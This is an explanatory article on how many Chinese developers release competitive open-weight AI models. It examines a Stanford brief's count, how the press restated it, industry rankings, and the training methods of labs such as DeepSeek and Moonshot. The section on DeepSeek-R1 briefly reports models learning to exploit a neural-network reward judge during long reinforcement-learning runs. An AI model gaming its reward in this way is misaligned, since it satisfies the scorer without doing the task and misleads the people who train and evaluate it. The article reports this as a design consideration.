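# How many Chinese developers make competitive open-weight AI models: Stanford's count and the evidence for it

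## What the Stanford brief counted

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify it. Chinese companies released many of the strongest such models in 2025. That December, two research groups at Stanford University, the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and the DigiChina Project, published a policy brief that said more than a dozen Chinese organizations were releasing powerful models openly. In January 2026, press coverage turned this into a dozen developers whose models match the global competition. That claim needs considerably more evidence, because a developer can release a capable model without having reached the level of the best companies in the world.

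### Open weights, licenses and the frontier

A large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, which determine what text the model produces for a given input. Some developers keep the weights private and offer access only through an app or a paid programming interface (API); their models are closed. Others post the weights on a site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, so users can run the model on their own machines without the developer's involvement. The Stanford brief, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), calls a model open if its weights are free to download, use and modify.

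That is a lower standard than open source. Young (2026) explains in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* that many developers think a truly open-source model must also come with its source code and training data. Companies seldom publish the data. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay, a director of the Stanford institute, described open weights as "open distribution", because a user who can run the model still cannot see how the developer built it. Landay thinks almost no lab, American or Chinese, comes close to meeting the stricter standard. A count based on that standard would include very few Chinese developers, so everything that follows depends on the looser definition.

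Open weights come with a license, which sets the legal terms of use. The two that matter most here, Apache 2.0 and MIT, come from the open-source software movement and predate today's language models. Both are permissive, meaning that anyone may use the material commercially, change it and pass it on. Apache 2.0 also grants users the right to use any patents the developer holds on the released material. Some companies write their own variants. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released its Kimi K2 model under a modified MIT license that requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model.

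Many of the Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts (MoE). An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word). An MoE model contains many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion of them per token, roughly 3 percent. The active number largely determines how much calculation each token takes, while the total determines how much memory the hardware needs, so comparing models by total size alone can mislead.

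The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given date. It moves every few months, and in 2025 closed American models set it. The best open-weight models form a lower, "open" frontier. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put leading open models less than a year behind leading closed ones. A model some months behind the frontier can still be powerful in the ordinary sense, and much of the confusion over the Stanford count comes from the difference between "powerful" and "frontier".

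### The authors and their purpose

Stanford HAI released the brief on 16 December 2025. Its rankings and company details are current to 4 December. The brief has five authors. Caroline Meinhardt and Sabina Nong work on AI policy at the institute. Graham Webster edits DigiChina, which analyses Chinese technology policy from primary sources and translates many of them. Tatsunori Hashimoto and Christopher Manning are Stanford computer scientists who work on language models.

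The approaching anniversary of DeepSeek-R1 prompted the brief. DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released this reasoning model in January 2025. Its capability and low cost startled investors so much that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. American discussion of Chinese AI then focused on DeepSeek. Meinhardt and colleagues wanted to broaden it to other Chinese developers while policymakers were considering restrictions on who can build the most advanced AI. DigiChina announced the brief as a survey of Chinese open-weight AI that profiles four model families and assesses the policy implications.

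The brief is a policy analysis, and counting developers was not its main purpose. About a third of its 18 pages covers business strategies, the Chinese government's role and consequences for other countries. The count takes up one sentence, which reappears in large type on the next page.

### From "powerful" to "match global competition"

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen organizations in China that have built "powerful AI models", release them openly and are still bringing out new ones. The technology news site The Decoder covered the brief in *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which the aggregator Provenance Brief (2026) listed on 10 January 2026. The article contains three different versions of the claim.

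| Where the claim stands | How many | What they do | How good the models are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford brief | More than a dozen organizations | Develop and openly release | "powerful" |
| The Decoder, summary box | At least a dozen developers | Build | "match global competition" |
| The Decoder, opening sentence | At least a dozen institutions | Produce | "state-of-the-art" |
| The Decoder, body of the article | More than a dozen organizations | Openly publish | "high-performance" |

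The version in the body is a fair paraphrase, but the two at the top, which most readers will remember, claim more than the original. A model can be "powerful" while trailing the best by half a year, whereas "state-of-the-art" and "match" compare each developer with the strongest competitors anywhere. Finding a dozen organizations with capable models available for download would confirm the Stanford sentence, but not The Decoder's summary, which also requires each of the twelve to have a model as good as the best from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

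The two stronger versions also omit the word "openly". Without it, closed models would count too, and readers can't tell that the Stanford brief was describing only the part of Chinese AI that releases its weights. The change from "more than a dozen" to "at least a dozen" is trivial by comparison.

The Decoder's idea of parity has a basis in the brief. In their summary, Meinhardt and colleagues write that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead" of their global counterparts in capabilities and adoption, a stronger claim than most of what follows. But they say this of Chinese models as a group. Later they put the best Chinese open models at "near-state-of-the-art levels" and still describe them as marginally behind closed ones. The Decoder's writer seems to have applied these descriptions to all the organizations the brief counted. The leaderboard evidence for near-frontier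 performance comes mainly from a handful of labs, and nothing in the brief extends it to the rest.

The Decoder's article also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, and that every model at the top of Epoch's capability index since 2023 has come from the United States. If that is right, a dozen Chinese developers cannot all have been producing state-of-the-art models, unless "state-of-the-art" refers only to the best open-weight models or allows for a lag of some months.

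### The thirteen names

Meinhardt and colleagues name thirteen developers in their description of the field. Six are "AI tigers", the Chinese press's name for a group of highly valued startups.

| Developer | What it is | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud company | Qwen |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | AI tiger, spun out of Tsinghua University | GLM |
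| Moonshot AI | AI tiger | Kimi |
| MiniMax | AI tiger | MiniMax |
| Baichuan AI | AI tiger | Baichuan |
| StepFun | AI tiger | Step |
| 01.AI | AI tiger | Yi |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Nonprofit research institute | BGE, for text search |
| Tencent | Internet and games company | Hunyuan |
| Baidu | Search company | Ernie |
| Huawei | Maker of telecom equipment and chips | Pangu |
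| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok | Seed |

The brief does not describe these thirteen developers as the full list behind its count of more than a dozen. It introduces BAAI and the four large companies in the last rows with "e.g.", as examples. Its leaderboard table also includes a model from the delivery company Meituan, which is not among the thirteen. The Decoder's article repeats only twelve of the names, leaving out BAAI.

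The brief also gives no rule for which organizations to count. Such a rule would have to settle how capable a model must be to count as powerful, how recently the developer must have released one, and how to treat companies that adapt somebody else's model instead of training their own. Baidu, for example, had long argued for closed models but changed course in June 2025, when it released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family. Whether one family of models makes Baidu an organization that "continues" to release openly is a matter of judgement.

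The Stanford brief links its count to a ranking of 19 Chinese labs that the newsletter Interconnects published in the summer of 2025. It also credits Nathan Lambert, who runs the newsletter, and the analyst Florian Brand with sharing data and analysis, so the brief and the ranking are not two independent counts. The ranking measures the quality and quantity of each lab's contributions to the open ecosystem, which its writers distinguish from "raw ability". A lab can do well on that measure by releasing many small, useful models, even if none is near the frontier. That measure fits the Stanford wording but does not support The Decoder's.

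The list of names does not follow the ranking exactly, since it includes Baichuan and 01.AI, which have no entries of their own in the ranking. They were probably included as members of the tiger group, for which the brief cites a January 2025 article on China's top six AI "unicorns", private startups worth more than a billion dollars. Unicorn status depends on investors' valuations, which are weak evidence of which startups were still releasing strong open models at the end of the year.

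Meinhardt and colleagues say that a comprehensive mapping of the Chinese open-model field is "beyond the scope of this brief". They instead profile four "handpicked" model families, chosen to show a range of developers and designs: Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. For each family, they describe the developer's ownership and valuation and the models' sizes, license and main strengths. They do not give comparable detail on the other nine developers on their list, and they warn that the set of most advanced models could change within months.

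### What the authors concluded about the field

From the four profiles and their wider reading Meinhardt and colleagues draw four conclusions:

- Many kinds of organization build open models in China, among them startups, research institutes and large technology companies, so that DeepSeek is one player in a deep field.
- The best Chinese open-weight models score close to the frontier in general reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.
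- Chinese developers favor designs that economize on computing power, MoE above all, partly because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips.
- Licenses have become more permissive, and developers now offer more variants of each model, from versions small enough for a phone to ones that need powerful servers.

Only the first of these directly concerns the number of developers. The second is about the quality of the best models, and the other two describe how the developers work and their publishing terms. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), published six weeks later, also describes design choices and permissive licenses as characteristic of the Chinese field.

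The Stanford brief illustrates the change in licenses with an example that is partly wrong. It says that Alibaba restricted the smallest (3-billion-parameter) and largest (72-billion) variants of its 2024 model Qwen2.5 to research use. Alibaba did treat these two differently, releasing all the other open variants under Apache 2.0, according to the Qwen team's announcement. The 3B model carries a research license, as Qwen's model page (2024) shows. But the 72B model is covered by Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), which allows commercial use and requires a separate license only for products with more than 100 million monthly users. There is still a trend toward looser terms, since Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 in April 2025, but the change for Alibaba's largest model was smaller than the brief suggests.

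### The brief's own cautions

Meinhardt and colleagues are more open about the weaknesses of their evidence than the coverage might suggest, though The Decoder reported several of their warnings. They note that developers can game public leaderboards and that many benchmark results come from the developers themselves. In all four of their profiles, they label the high scores as self-reported. They cite the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, which found that many leading models perform differently in independent tests than in their makers' reports. Benchmarks also vary in quality and often fail to measure what their designers intended. Meinhardt and colleagues still consider them useful for comparison, especially indices that combine many tests, but not a definitive measure of capability.

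The brief also cautions that use is hard to measure. Anyone can copy an open model and run it privately, so no single source records where it ends up, and counts from Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub capture only part of its use. The brief says that China's lead in adoption, then about a year old, may not last, and that it is still uncertain whether giving models away will be profitable. It deals almost entirely with language models, although several of the thirteen developers also make image, video and speech models.

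Their last reservation is that the Chinese government, which has encouraged open-source development since at least 2017, could change its mind after a serious incident or a threat to national security. Eight months later, one of the five, Webster (2026), wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the open releases had continued and that Xi Jinping had endorsed openness in a speech that July, while also calling for security and control. Webster thinks Beijing has the power to stop the releases, has so far seen no unacceptable risk in them, and has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

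## Three views of how broad the Chinese field is

Specialists who follow Chinese open-weight models agree on many of the facts but describe the field in three ways. Some see a deep field in which new labs catch up with the leaders every few months. Others think only four or five labs compete and the rest follow. Still others note that the United States has about as many open-weight labs as China, and attribute China's lead to the size of its models, their licenses and their influence. Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand of Interconnects have published evidence for all three views.

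### A deep field that replaces its own leaders

In the Stanford brief, Meinhardt and colleagues argue that there is "a deep bench of other Chinese developers" behind DeepSeek and Alibaba, any of whom might produce the next leading model. Their leaderboard table shows how quickly rankings can change. It lists the 25 open models with the highest scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them and vote for the better one. On 4 December 2025, DeepSeek-R1, released that January, ranked 22nd by score. Newer models from Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan had overtaken it, as had DeepSeek's own later releases.

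A year after R1, Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) described "DeepSeek moments" as normal. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax had each produced a widely noticed model within months. According to the article, additional developers came from companies that had previously concentrated on applications, such as Meituan, the phone maker Xiaomi, the video site Bilibili and the social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English). Once open releases made strong reasoning cheaply available, it became practical for these companies to train a model in-house and tune it with their own users and data. Tencent took a similar path, first building DeepSeek's model into its consumer products and then stepping up its own open releases from May 2025, mostly in vision, video and 3D. If this account is right, every strong open release makes it cheaper for the next company to start,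 and the number of developers should grow.

Lambert had already remarked on the speed of this process in November 2025, when Moonshot released a reasoning version of Kimi K2. In Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, Lambert wrote that some labs with top benchmark scores "literally started their foundation model effort after DeepSeek R1" (a foundation model is a large general-purpose model), and that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to roughly match the best open models. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi were becoming household names, and Lambert thought Z.ai, Meituan and Ant Group, the payments company behind the Ling models, might join them in 2026. This is an experienced observer's judgment, but Lambert did not list the labs or their starting dates. The comparison also covers only open models, and Lambert guessed that the best closed models were still four to six months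 ahead, or more.

There is also an economic argument for depth. Lambert (2026) points out in *How open model ecosystems compound* that most of the computing power behind a leading model goes into research and development rather than the final training run. China's leading labs all publish their models, which could lower costs for all of them, presumably because one lab does not have to repeat what another has already shown to work. Lambert thinks this may let Chinese labs keep building for longer than outsiders expect.

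Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, described a close race at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026 that brought together senior people from several of the main labs. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Tang said that the Chinese models, Qwen and Kimi included, were "really chasing each other". Tang said of the day Z.ai released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, "On that particular day, we were in front." But the lead can change hands often among just three or four companies, so frequent changes are weaker evidence for a dozen strong developers than they seem.

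### A few leaders and many followers

The ranking that the Stanford brief links to its own count shows a much steeper drop from the top labs to the rest. In August 2025, Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* sorted 19 labs into five tiers. In December, *2025 Open Models Year in Review* (Brand and Lambert, 2025) updated the ranking, adding Western organizations and a tier for specialists. The table omits the Western organizations.

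| Tier | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) | DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot |
| Close competitors | Moonshot, Z.ai | Z.ai, MiniMax |
| Noteworthy | StepFun, Tencent, RedNote, MiniMax, InternLM/OpenGVLab, Skywork | StepFun, Ant Group, Meituan, Tencent |
| Specialists | (no such tier) | RedNote, Xiaomi |
| On the rise | ByteDance, OpenBMB, Xiaomi, Baidu | ByteDance, OpenBMB, Baidu, InternLM, OpenGVLab, Skywork |
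| Honorable mentions | Multimodal Art Projection, Alibaba's international commerce unit, BAAI, Ant Group, Huawei | BAAI, Multimodal Art Projection, Huawei |

The August tiers reflect the kind of lab as well as the strength of its models. DeepSeek and Qwen were at the top because they rivaled Western companies in model quality and release frequency. Moonshot and Z.ai had recently matched their performance but had yet to show that they could keep up the pace. The "noteworthy" labs were new to open releases, had models with "inferior capabilities", or worked mainly on something other than text. Tencent, for example, was best known for video and 3D models, and its language models had strict licenses and performance that users could find elsewhere. Labs "on the rise" were either just starting with open models, like Baidu with its single open family, or working more like academic groups. The honorable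 mentions were the remaining labs that Interconnects was watching.

Only four of the 19 labs were in the top two tiers. People in the Chinese industry seem to draw the line in the same place. The transcript of the January summit refers to the "Four Heavenly Kings" of open source. According to the transcript, three of them attended, presumably Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and DeepSeek did not. Of the thirteen developers that the Stanford brief names, the same four were in the top two tiers in August. MiniMax, StepFun and Tencent were in the middle tier, and ByteDance, Baidu, BAAI and Huawei were lower. Baichuan and 01.AI were not listed.

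Even the total of 19 slightly overstates the number of Chinese developers. It includes Skywork, a company from Singapore, and a second Alibaba unit, which mostly makes niche models based on Qwen. Without these two, 17 remain, or 16 if Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, also counts as part of Alibaba.

By December the top two tiers had grown from four labs to five. Moonshot had moved up to join DeepSeek and Alibaba, and MiniMax had risen from the middle tier after what Brand and Lambert called a remarkable leap from its "rather mediocre M1" to the "very capable M2". Meituan entered the list in the middle tier, and Ant Group rose there from the bottom. Brand and Lambert thought that many organizations in that tier could rise further by scaling up what they were already doing. The field was broadening but still had well short of a dozen leaders. No Western organization made the top two tiers,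 and Google, Nvidia, IBM and France's Mistral were all in the third.

These rankings are based on open releases, so a company that keeps its best models closed will rank low however good those models are. In December, Brand and Lambert placed OpenAI among the specialists, although its closed models were among the best in the world. ByteDance may be a similar case. Its Doubao app had more than 100 million daily users that month, according to Hugging Face, and Brand and Lambert called the company's research strong but saw little of that strength in its open releases. The tiers may therefore understate the number of capable Chinese companies.

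Adoption is even more concentrated. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from January 2026, credits "a handful of Chinese companies" with strong open models but finds that Qwen dominates adoption, with a smaller contribution from DeepSeek. It describes use of the 2025 newcomers, including Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot, as "actually quite limited". Hugging Face's figures for derivatives, the models that other people make by adapting a released one, show a similar pattern. By the middle of 2025, its library held more than 113,000 models built on Qwen and about 6,000 built on DeepSeek. Part of the gap exists because Alibaba publishes many small models that are easy to adapt. Kimi K2 Thinking takes up more than 600 gigabytes (Williams, 2025, *The best Chinese open-weight models*), so few people can run it at home, let alone retrain it. Low adoption is poor evidence that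 a model is weak, but this concentration means that most of the field's influence comes from one or two companies.

Some of the strongest doubts about China's position came from inside its leading labs. At the January summit, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), the technical lead for Qwen, put the chance at 20 percent and called even that very optimistic. ChinaTalk and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* both translate it this way, while Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* gives the figure as "Below 20 percent". Lin's main reason was computing power. He said the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much, and that companies such as OpenAI were putting a huge share of theirs into next-generation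 research, while his side used most of its own to serve existing customers.

Tang was no more optimistic, saying that the gap with the United States "might still be widening" because most American models are closed and success among open models can hide how far ahead they are. According to Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026), speakers agreed that Chinese developers had had a strong 2025, particularly in open models, but also warned of the gap. Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, was more hopeful and thought the probability "quite high", since Chinese teams quickly reproduce and often improve on what others have shown to be possible. But Yao said China would need to solve its shortage of advanced chips and find more people willing to bet on unproven research.

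Lin's 20 percent forecast is about first place in the world among all models, open and closed, so it cannot establish how many Chinese labs release good open models. But it is evidence against the press claim that a dozen of them match global competition. If a dozen had matched the American leaders, Lin, as Qwen's technical head, would have had little reason to think 20 percent optimistic.

### A US field of similar size

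Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#16)*, estimated in November that about 20 Chinese labs were releasing high-quality open models, and that the United States had a comparable number. They listed 13 active American labs, one of which had yet to release a model, and three more that had gone quiet, including Meta. In their view, the difference was that many of the American labs released smaller models under more restrictive licenses, "resulting in a far more muted impact".

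The strongest part of this argument is about model size. A small model can be excellent for its size and still lose to one with ten or a hundred times as many parameters, and public attention goes to the winner. Lambert and Brand judged that a 9-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, an American company, matched or beat Chinese models of similar size. But few American labs were releasing anything near the size of Kimi K2 or DeepSeek's flagships, so the contest at the top was mostly between Chinese companies.

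The point about licenses applies to only some American labs. Liquid AI, an American startup, restricts use by companies that make $10 million or more a year, and Google writes its own terms. But OpenAI, IBM and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) all use Apache 2.0, the same license as Alibaba's Qwen3. Tencent's terms in 2025 were also stricter than most American ones. Licenses explain why companies might avoid particular American models, but not why the permissively licensed American models had less influence than Qwen.

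The two countries were far apart in influence. Williams found that none of the American open models of 2025 was as good as the top Chinese ones, and quoted Lambert as saying that Qwen alone was "roughly matching the entire American open model ecosystem". If one Chinese company can match a whole country's output, having the same number of labs on each list is a poor guide to relative strength. Lambert is an interested party, having worked at Ai2, which is on the American list, while campaigning for more investment in American open models.

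Stanford's count of "more than a dozen" seems less remarkable beside an American list of similar length. It looks more like the normal result of counting everyone in a large country who releases a decent model.

### What divides the three views

Much of the disagreement is about what "competitive" means. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of open models behind the best closed ones at four months in May 2026, and at six to seven months for hacking skills that October. Also in May, Brand and Lambert (2026) reported in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested DeepSeek's V4 model and concluded that the distance to the American frontier was growing. A lag of a few months matters little to a company that wants a cheap model on its own servers, but a great deal to one buying help for expensive engineers. Yao gave the example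 of a model that gets nine of an engineer's ten daily tasks right and a weaker one that gets five. Finding and fixing the errors takes time, so businesses will pay extra for the best model.

The choice of test can reverse the order of two labs. Williams lists OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at 61 points on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 at 56. On Chatbot Arena that month, GLM-4.6 led all open models, while gpt-oss-120b ranked below 22 Chinese releases.

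A second disagreement is over whether to count developers that build on other developers' models. By August 2025 Skywork had stopped training models from scratch and was adapting ones built on Qwen. InternVL3, a vision model from a group with close ties to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also uses Qwen for its language part, and Huawei has faced accusations of reusing Qwen without saying so. Anyone who counts only developers that train their own base models has to drop some names and investigate others. In *Latest open artifacts (#11)*, Lambert and Brand (2025) report that about 60 percent of the notable open releases they had covered came from Western organizations, but that most of those relied on Chinese models. Counting only the makers of base models would therefore cut the Western total too, and sharply shrink the West's lead.

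It is also unclear how to count the United States because its most capable developers keep their best models closed, so a comparison of open models leaves out most of its strength. Including closed models changes which country looks ahead and adds back Chinese companies such as ByteDance, whose open releases understate their abilities. Whether to count makers of small or specialized models is similarly unclear. Lambert and Brand include them for both countries, which keeps their comparison consistent but makes both lists long.

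Whether the breadth lasts depends on money as well as skill. Training costs keep rising, and many observers expected the weaker labs to merge or give up. Liu writes that Chinese startups have fewer investors to turn to than American ones, which pushed Z.ai and MiniMax to go public in January 2026, raising $560 million and $620 million. Yet Xiaomi, in the fourth of the five tiers in August 2025, had tied with Moonshot for the best open model on the Intelligence Index by April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The consolidation had still not happened by August 2026. Brand and Lambert, who had expected it, reported in *Latest open artifacts (#23)* (2026) that more companies were training strong models and more of them were releasing the weights, in both the United States and China.

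## The six Chinese labs with the strongest open releases of 2025

The models that best support the Stanford count came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and Meituan. The brief's table of 25 high-scoring open models has 23 Chinese entries, all from these companies except MiniMax, which shared a tier with Z.ai in Brand and Lambert's December ranking. The labs' technical reports are good evidence of how they built their models, since outsiders can inspect the weights and try the methods, but most of the scores are self-reported and so are weaker evidence of quality.

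At the top of their ranges, all six labs use the MoE design.

| Lab | Model | Release in 2025 | Total parameters | Active per token | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | August | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 1 December | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (largest) | 29 April | 235 billion | 22 billion | Apache 2.0 |
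| Alibaba | Qwen3 2507 (largest) | July | 235 billion | 22 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| MiniMax | M1 | June | 456 billion | 46 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| MiniMax | M2 | October | 230 billion | 10 billion | MIT |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 11 July | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | November | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | 28 July | 355 billion | 32 billion | MIT |
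| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | 30 September | 355 billion | 32 billion | MIT |
| Meituan | LongCat-Flash | September | 560 billion | about 27 billion | MIT |

Published parameter counts differ by a few percent because only some include auxiliary layers. Williams, for instance, lists DeepSeek's models at 685 billion and GLM-4.6 at 357 billion.

### What a small active share saves

Kimi K2 is the largest model in the table and has the smallest active share. Each of its MoE layers contains 384 experts, and the router picks eight of them, or 2.1 percent, for each token. Every token also passes through the attention layers, a shared expert in each MoE layer and one dense layer, so 32.6 billion of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters are active, or 3.1 percent.

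Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. That is about 65 billion operations for Kimi K2 and about 2.1 trillion, 32 times as many, for a dense model of the same size. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per active parameter per token, so K2's pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The dense model would have needed nearly 10²⁶, which is the same ratio.

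The factor of 32 overstates the design's benefit, however, because a trillion-parameter dense model would probably be better than K2. In *Kimi K2*, Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) report small-scale experiments that allow a fairer comparison. They kept the number of active parameters fixed and varied the total number of experts. To reach the same error on unseen text, a model with eight times as many experts as it activates needed 1.69 times as much computation as one with 48 times as many, while a model with 32 times as many needed 1.15 times as much. Extra experts help, but with diminishing returns, and they complicate the hardware setup.

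The design does not save memory, because the router may pick any expert for the next token and the machine has to keep all of them in memory. At one byte per parameter, K2's weights take up more than a terabyte. Moonshot trained the model on Nvidia H800 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the weights alone would need 14 of them. K2 Thinking's download is smaller, at 600 gigabytes, because Moonshot stores most of its weights in four bits each, but it still takes up most of the memory in an eight-chip server. A company can share that memory among many simultaneous users, but someone running the model alone at home needs enough for a trillion parameters while using only 3 percent of them at a time.

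Long documents still take a lot of computation with MoE, because it doesn't reduce the amount needed for attention, the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens. Moonshot therefore used 64 attention heads in K2, the parallel units that perform this step, instead of the 128 in DeepSeek-V3. According to *Kimi K2*, doubling the heads would have raised the computation for a 128,000-token text by 83 percent while lowering the model's error by only 0.5 to 1.2 percent.

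### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a general model from December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first describes an experimental version called R1-Zero. Developers usually start post-training by having the model imitate good answers. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped this step and went straight to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it.

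Simple programs calculated the rewards. For a math problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it ran the code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound. DeepSeek decided against using another neural network as the judge, because in long training runs models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

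The learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. DeepSeek used 16. If attempt *i* earns the reward rᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean m and standard deviation s, the attempt's "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, while limiting how far a single update can move the model. Suppose that four of the 16 attempts are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the question contributes no signal, so useful questions are ones the model gets right only some of the time. An older method, PPO, estimates the expected reward with a second network about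 as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

In DeepSeek's own tests, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. The model's answers also grew longer, and it checked its steps and tried alternatives more often, although no one had given it examples of doing so.

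But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping to one language, further fine-tuning on a broad mix of tasks, and a last round of reinforcement learning. In that last round, a neural network did score the answers to open-ended questions, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit it.

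R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, barely above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval, which tests the quality of a model's answers in ordinary conversation, R1 scored 87.6, up from R1-Zero's 24.7. Automatically checked rewards therefore produced most of R1's mathematical skill, and the added stages produced most of its conversational ability.

The method needs reliable automatic rewards, which Guo and colleagues say are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. Checking answers to software engineering tasks took so long that DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on them, and R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering.

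### R1 and the move to open licenses

DeepSeek's choice of license may have influenced other labs as much as its training method did. V3 had a custom license that restricted use, but R1, released less than a month later, had the MIT license. Brand and Lambert think this inspired many labs, especially Chinese ones, to release their models openly and on similar terms. According to Hugging Face, Apache 2.0 became almost the default for Chinese open models after R1. Every model in the table above uses Apache 2.0, MIT or a lightly modified MIT license.

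The timing is consistent with DeepSeek's influence, but other pressures may also have contributed. Alibaba and Z.ai had released open models in 2024, so they did not get the idea from R1. Z.ai also had a commercial motive. Its product director, Zixuan Li, told ChinaTalk that a Chinese company has to be open to win acceptance from some customers, "because people will not use your API to try your models." Customers wary of sending data to a Chinese company can test an open model on their own machines. Li estimated that Z.ai earns only 5 or 10 percent of the revenue from services built on GLM. Williams says that is enough for now, but that the company might return to closed models if its incentives changed.

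R1 probably mattered more to companies that had kept their main models closed, such as Moonshot. DeepSeek had shown that a small company could become world-famous within days by giving away its best model. By November, Lambert and Brand described a standard "playbook" for Chinese releases. A lab builds a following on Twitter, arranges for Western hosting services and software tools to support the model on release day, offers free access temporarily, and then sells a cheaper coding subscription than Anthropic's.

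### DeepSeek's V3.1 and V3.2

V3.1, released in August, combined quick answers and step-by-step reasoning in one model. Its successor, V3.2, has the same architecture except for a kind of attention that takes less computation. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduces a small component, the "lightning indexer", that gives each earlier token a rough relevance score. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token document, that is 1.6 percent of the text. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but each comparison takes very little computation.

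DeepSeek made this change by training V3.1 further instead of starting from scratch. It first froze V3.1's weights and trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps, to predict which tokens the full attention gave the most weight. It then switched on token selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. In DeepSeek's tests, the experimental version of V3.2 performed about as well as V3.1. On an outside benchmark for long documents, it scored four points higher.

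DeepSeek also spent far more on reinforcement learning. The post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10 percent of the pretraining cost, and the lab generated more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 tasks to teach the model to use tools. DeepSeek reports that V3.2 performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. It also says an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

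Yet *DeepSeek-V3.2* opens by acknowledging that closed models had recently been improving faster and that the gap "appears to be widening". This carries some weight because DeepSeek had good reason to prefer the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the gap to three weaknesses of open models: inefficient attention, too little computing power for post-training, and poor performance as agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools).

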